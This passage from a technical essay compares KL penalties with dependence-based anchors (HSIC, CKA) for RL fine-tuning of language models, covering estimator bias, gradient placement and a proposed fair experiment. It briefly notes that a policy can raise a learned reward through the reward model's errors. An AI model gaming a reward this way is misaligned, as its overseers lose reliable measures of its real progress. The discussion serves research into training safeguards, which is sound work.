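average reward error ≤ [KL + log E_q[exp(λ × error)]] / λ,

where E_q averages over the reference's responses. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the exponential average is infinite and the inequality says nothing, so this use of KL has the same weakness as the penalty.

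A more reliable reward also strengthens the case for a dependence anchor. The anchor's main disadvantage discussed in this section is that it permits large moves towards answers the reward overrates, but that freedom could be useful if the reward no longer overrates them. A KL cap of 10 nats would exclude the policy that Xu and colleagues found at 114 nats, whereas a dependence anchor might allow it while still rewarding some relation to the reference.

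## Estimating the penalties and comparing them fairly

Developers can't compute either penalty exactly for a language model, so they estimate it from samples. Some popular KL estimators change what training minimises. Dependence measures need more data and are sensitive to more settings.

### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL for a prompt is a sum over every possible response. With 20-token responses and Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² of them. Developers instead sample a few responses from the policy and compare the probabilities that the two models give them. If w is the reference's probability for a response divided by the policy's, the three common estimators are

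K1 = −log w, K2 = ½(log w)², K3 = w − 1 − log w.

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. K3 adds w − 1 to K1, a term that averages to zero over the policy's responses and often cancels some of the noise. The table shows all three estimates for the earlier three-answer example, using the best policy at β = 1, whose KL is 0.34 nats.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C | Average | Standard deviation |
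|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.68 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| K2 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| K3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

K2 is biased upward. K3 has the right average and about a quarter of K1's standard deviation, which explains its popularity.

K3 becomes unreliable when the policy almost never gives an answer that is likely under the reference. At β = 0.1 the policy nearly always answers C, and the KL is 2.30 nats. K3 is only 1.40 for answer C. The rest of its average comes from B, which appears once in 11,000 responses, and A, which appears once in 70 million. In about nine out of ten batches of 1,000 responses, K3 would therefore give an estimate of 1.40. K1 is 2.30 for answer C, so its estimate is almost always right.

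Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found a similar problem in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Its KL from the original model was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, K1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute K3's noise to negative reviews, which the original model wrote far more often than the fine-tuned one, and its bias to numerical errors.

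Their own estimator also samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. This kept the average at 6.76 and cut the standard deviation to 0.11. They then trained 18 models with this estimator and 18 with K1. The new estimator was used to train 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

Developers often limit noise by clipping extreme log-ratios, but this introduces its own bias. At β = 0.04, clipping at 10 nats would reduce the penalty for the earlier 50-nat disaster from 2 to 0.4. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a limit on the sampling error that remains after clipping. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, doubling the number of prompts lowers that limit by 29%, while doubling the responses per prompt lowers it by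 only 8%.

### When the gradient belongs to a different penalty

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's weights changes both the estimate for a given response and the probability of sampling that response. If developers add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, they capture only the first effect.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating K1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model. Differentiating K2 gives the correct gradient for reverse KL, even though its estimate of the KL value is biased. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of forward KL.

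GRPO popularized putting the K3 estimator in the loss, so a team that reports a reverse KL penalty may be applying a forward one, which has a different best policy. With longer responses, the penalty also differs from the usual forward KL because it compares the two models' token probabilities on text generated by the policy rather than the reference.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it. K1 then gives the correct gradient. K3 gives the gradient of reverse KL minus forward KL, so training can lower the penalty by dropping answers that the reference would give. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried all four combinations while training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths. The middle column describes single-token answers.

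| Estimator and placement | What training reduces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable choice. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19% higher with K1 on college science questions and 6% higher on maths. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4% higher on science and 16% higher on maths. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but it didn't consistently help more outside the training subject.

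Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree with putting the penalty in the reward. There it penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows, which they found unhelpful for long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards. They prefer a penalty on each token in the loss, with an estimator that has the right average and gradient. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. However, it also replaced the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's own weights, so the result provides little evidence about preserving the original model.

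The choice matters most when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with a weak penalty and found almost the same trade-off between reward and KL with K3 in the loss as with the correct gradient. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion one, K3 in the loss barely reduced the KL. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that occasional spikes in K3 derailed training, while K2 remained stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends putting KL in the reward and recording the estimator and its placement for every run. Without that record, readers can't tell whether two experiments with "a KL penalty" tested the same anchor.

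### Why dependence is harder to estimate

A developer can estimate KL on small batches and average the results. This doesn't work for dependence, which exists only across different inputs. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and the reference refuses exactly those, 92% of batches of eight contain no refusal. Because the reference never refuses in those batches, estimates from them can't capture any dependence on its refusals.

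Small batches also make HSIC too high on average. Suppose a batch of n cases has equally many reference values of 0 and 1, and the predictions are the same values in random order. With the standard estimator, HSIC then averages 1/(n − 1) of its value for perfect agreement, which is 33% for four cases, 14% for eight and 0.4% for 256. With a linear kernel, this false dependence also grows with the spread of the predictions, so training can increase the reward somewhat by making the predictions vary more, even at random.

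The bias is far worse for CKA when a model has many features. For two unrelated models whose features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of features and n is the number of texts. With Llama's 4,096 features and 32 texts, one set of features per text, CKA would be about 0.99. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 400,000 texts. Real features vary mostly in fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller. A corrected estimator leaves out each text's similarity to itself, which removes the bias from HSIC but not the noise.

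HSIC also depends strongly on the kernel width. Suppose half the reference values are 0, half are 1, and the predictions match them exactly. With a squared-exponential kernel for both the reference values and the predictions, HSIC is 0.25 at a width of 0.1, 0.039 at a width of 1 and 0.000006 at a width of 10. A penalty strength that suits one width may therefore have almost no effect at another.

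A narrow width isn't a safe choice either. If all the values are different and the width is much smaller than the gaps between them, each case resembles only itself. HSIC is then (n − 1)/n² for any predictions, including shuffled ones. Training also receives almost no signal, because the kernel's slope is close to zero. *Kernel Methods and Their Derivatives* (Johnson, Laparra and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this slope. For two values 1 apart and a width of 0.1, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

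HSIC can need a lot of data. In *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to tell whether an image classifier had trained on a given set of pictures, by measuring dependence between its outputs on two halves of the set. The results varied with kernel width and improved with larger sets. For one network, the F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, rose from 0.62 with 400 pictures to 0.83 with 2,000. Anchoring involves a stronger relation than this, so it may need fewer cases, but reinforcement learning batches are often small. Shah and colleagues, for example, used a batch size of 256.

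The number of similarities grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 256 has 65,536 pairs, which a computer handles easily. A set of 100,000 has 10 billion, and each table of similarities would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. With linear kernels, developers can avoid these tables by working with the features directly. Even then, the gradient for each output depends on all the other outputs in the batch, so developers can't simply split a large batch into parts and add up the gradients, as they can with KL.

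### Whether CKA tracks behaviour

CKA can be high for models that behave differently, and low when behaviour has changed little. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3.5-9B, CKA stayed high when the model lost some of its scientific knowledge, and a penalty that cut CKA to 0.19 only slightly reduced the accuracy the model regained.

A single extreme input can cause either error. Suppose two models each have one feature, and the two features take unrelated values of around 1 on 999 prompts but both equal 200 on the last. Their CKA is 0.95 because the last prompt accounts for nearly all the variation. If the models instead agree exactly on the 999 prompts, but the last value is 200 in one model and 0 in the other, their CKA is 0.02.

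CKA is still useful for ranking models that weren't trained to score well on it, because a bias that affects every model similarly has little effect on their ranking. Lin and Sun ranked compressed versions of Llama by damage, using both CKA and their own score. When computed on eight texts, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.903 with the loss changes on 512 texts, compared with 0.932 for their score. When both measures were computed on 512 texts, they did about equally well.

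Training towards a high CKA is riskier. In the example with one extreme prompt, the easiest way to raise CKA is to enlarge the shared extreme value, which does not restore agreement on the other 999 prompts. Since training can greatly lower CKA with little effect on accuracy, it could probably also raise CKA without restoring what the model had lost. Developers who use CKA as an anchor therefore need other measures to judge the result.

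### A fair head-to-head test

A fair experiment would start every run from the same language model, keep a frozen copy as the reference, and use the same training prompts and reward. Both anchors should act on the same stored set of varied prompts, since rehearsing more old material would give one method an advantage unrelated to its formula. The KL anchor should use the K1 estimator in the reward or exact KL at each position.

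The dependence anchor needs a number for each response. One option is to store four candidate responses to each prompt and record the log-probability that each model gives them. Subtracting each model's average for the prompt prevents the anchor from rewarding the models just for giving higher log-probabilities on the same prompts. The anchor would then reward a positive correlation between the remaining values over the whole batch. Ordinary correlation has no kernel width to choose, averages zero for unrelated outputs and penalises the trained model when its values run opposite to the reference's. Separate runs could test HSIC, the measure from the geoscience work.

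Penalty strengths aren't comparable between anchors, so each anchor needs a range of strengths, from one that barely affects training to one that nearly stops it. Testing KL, correlation and HSIC at five strengths each, with three random seeds per setting, takes 45 runs. Three more runs without an anchor bring the total to 48.

A fair comparison measures each penalty's losses at equal task gain. Suppose the KL run ends with a gain of 4 points on the new task and a loss of 1 point elsewhere, while the correlation run gains 12 and loses 3. These final losses don't show which anchor is better, because the gains differ. If the correlation run had lost only half a point by the time it had gained 4, it was the better anchor. Lin and Sun similarly compared their anchor with two weight penalties at settings with matching task loss. If the reward is a learned model, an independent judge should measure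 the gain, because the proxy reward may be rising through the reward model's errors.

The outcome measures should use new prompts and should not be the quantities that either anchor optimises:

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Exact behaviour | How often the model still gives the reference's answer, where that answer was right |
| Ordering | How often the model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, compared with the reference |
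| Rules never broken | Number of dangerous requests the model helps with |
| Rare failures | Number of severe errors on a very large, varied set of ordinary prompts |

The last two need many prompts. If a model breaks no rule in 1,000 tries, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Testers need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

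The results would favour KL if, at the same task gain, it kept more of the reference's right answers and led to fewer broken rules and severe errors. They would favour dependence if it preserved ordering at least as well as KL, caused no more failures, and reached task gains that KL prevented at every useful strength. If dependence preserved ordering better but led to more broken rules, developers could use KL on dangerous prompts and dependence elsewhere. If the runs without an anchor preserved just as much at the same gain, both anchors would only be slowing learning.

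The results would be easier to interpret with the control that the ocean study lacked, a set of runs that shuffles the reference's values among the prompts before computing dependence.

The other is a reference with a known flaw. The team could make it overconfident by sharpening all its probabilities, then reward the policy for both accuracy and calibration. A dependence anchor should have its clearest advantage here, because the reference's ordering would remain useful even though its exact probabilities were wrong. If a policy trained with KL corrected the overconfidence just as well and preserved as much of the reference, there would be little reason to estimate dependence, which is harder.
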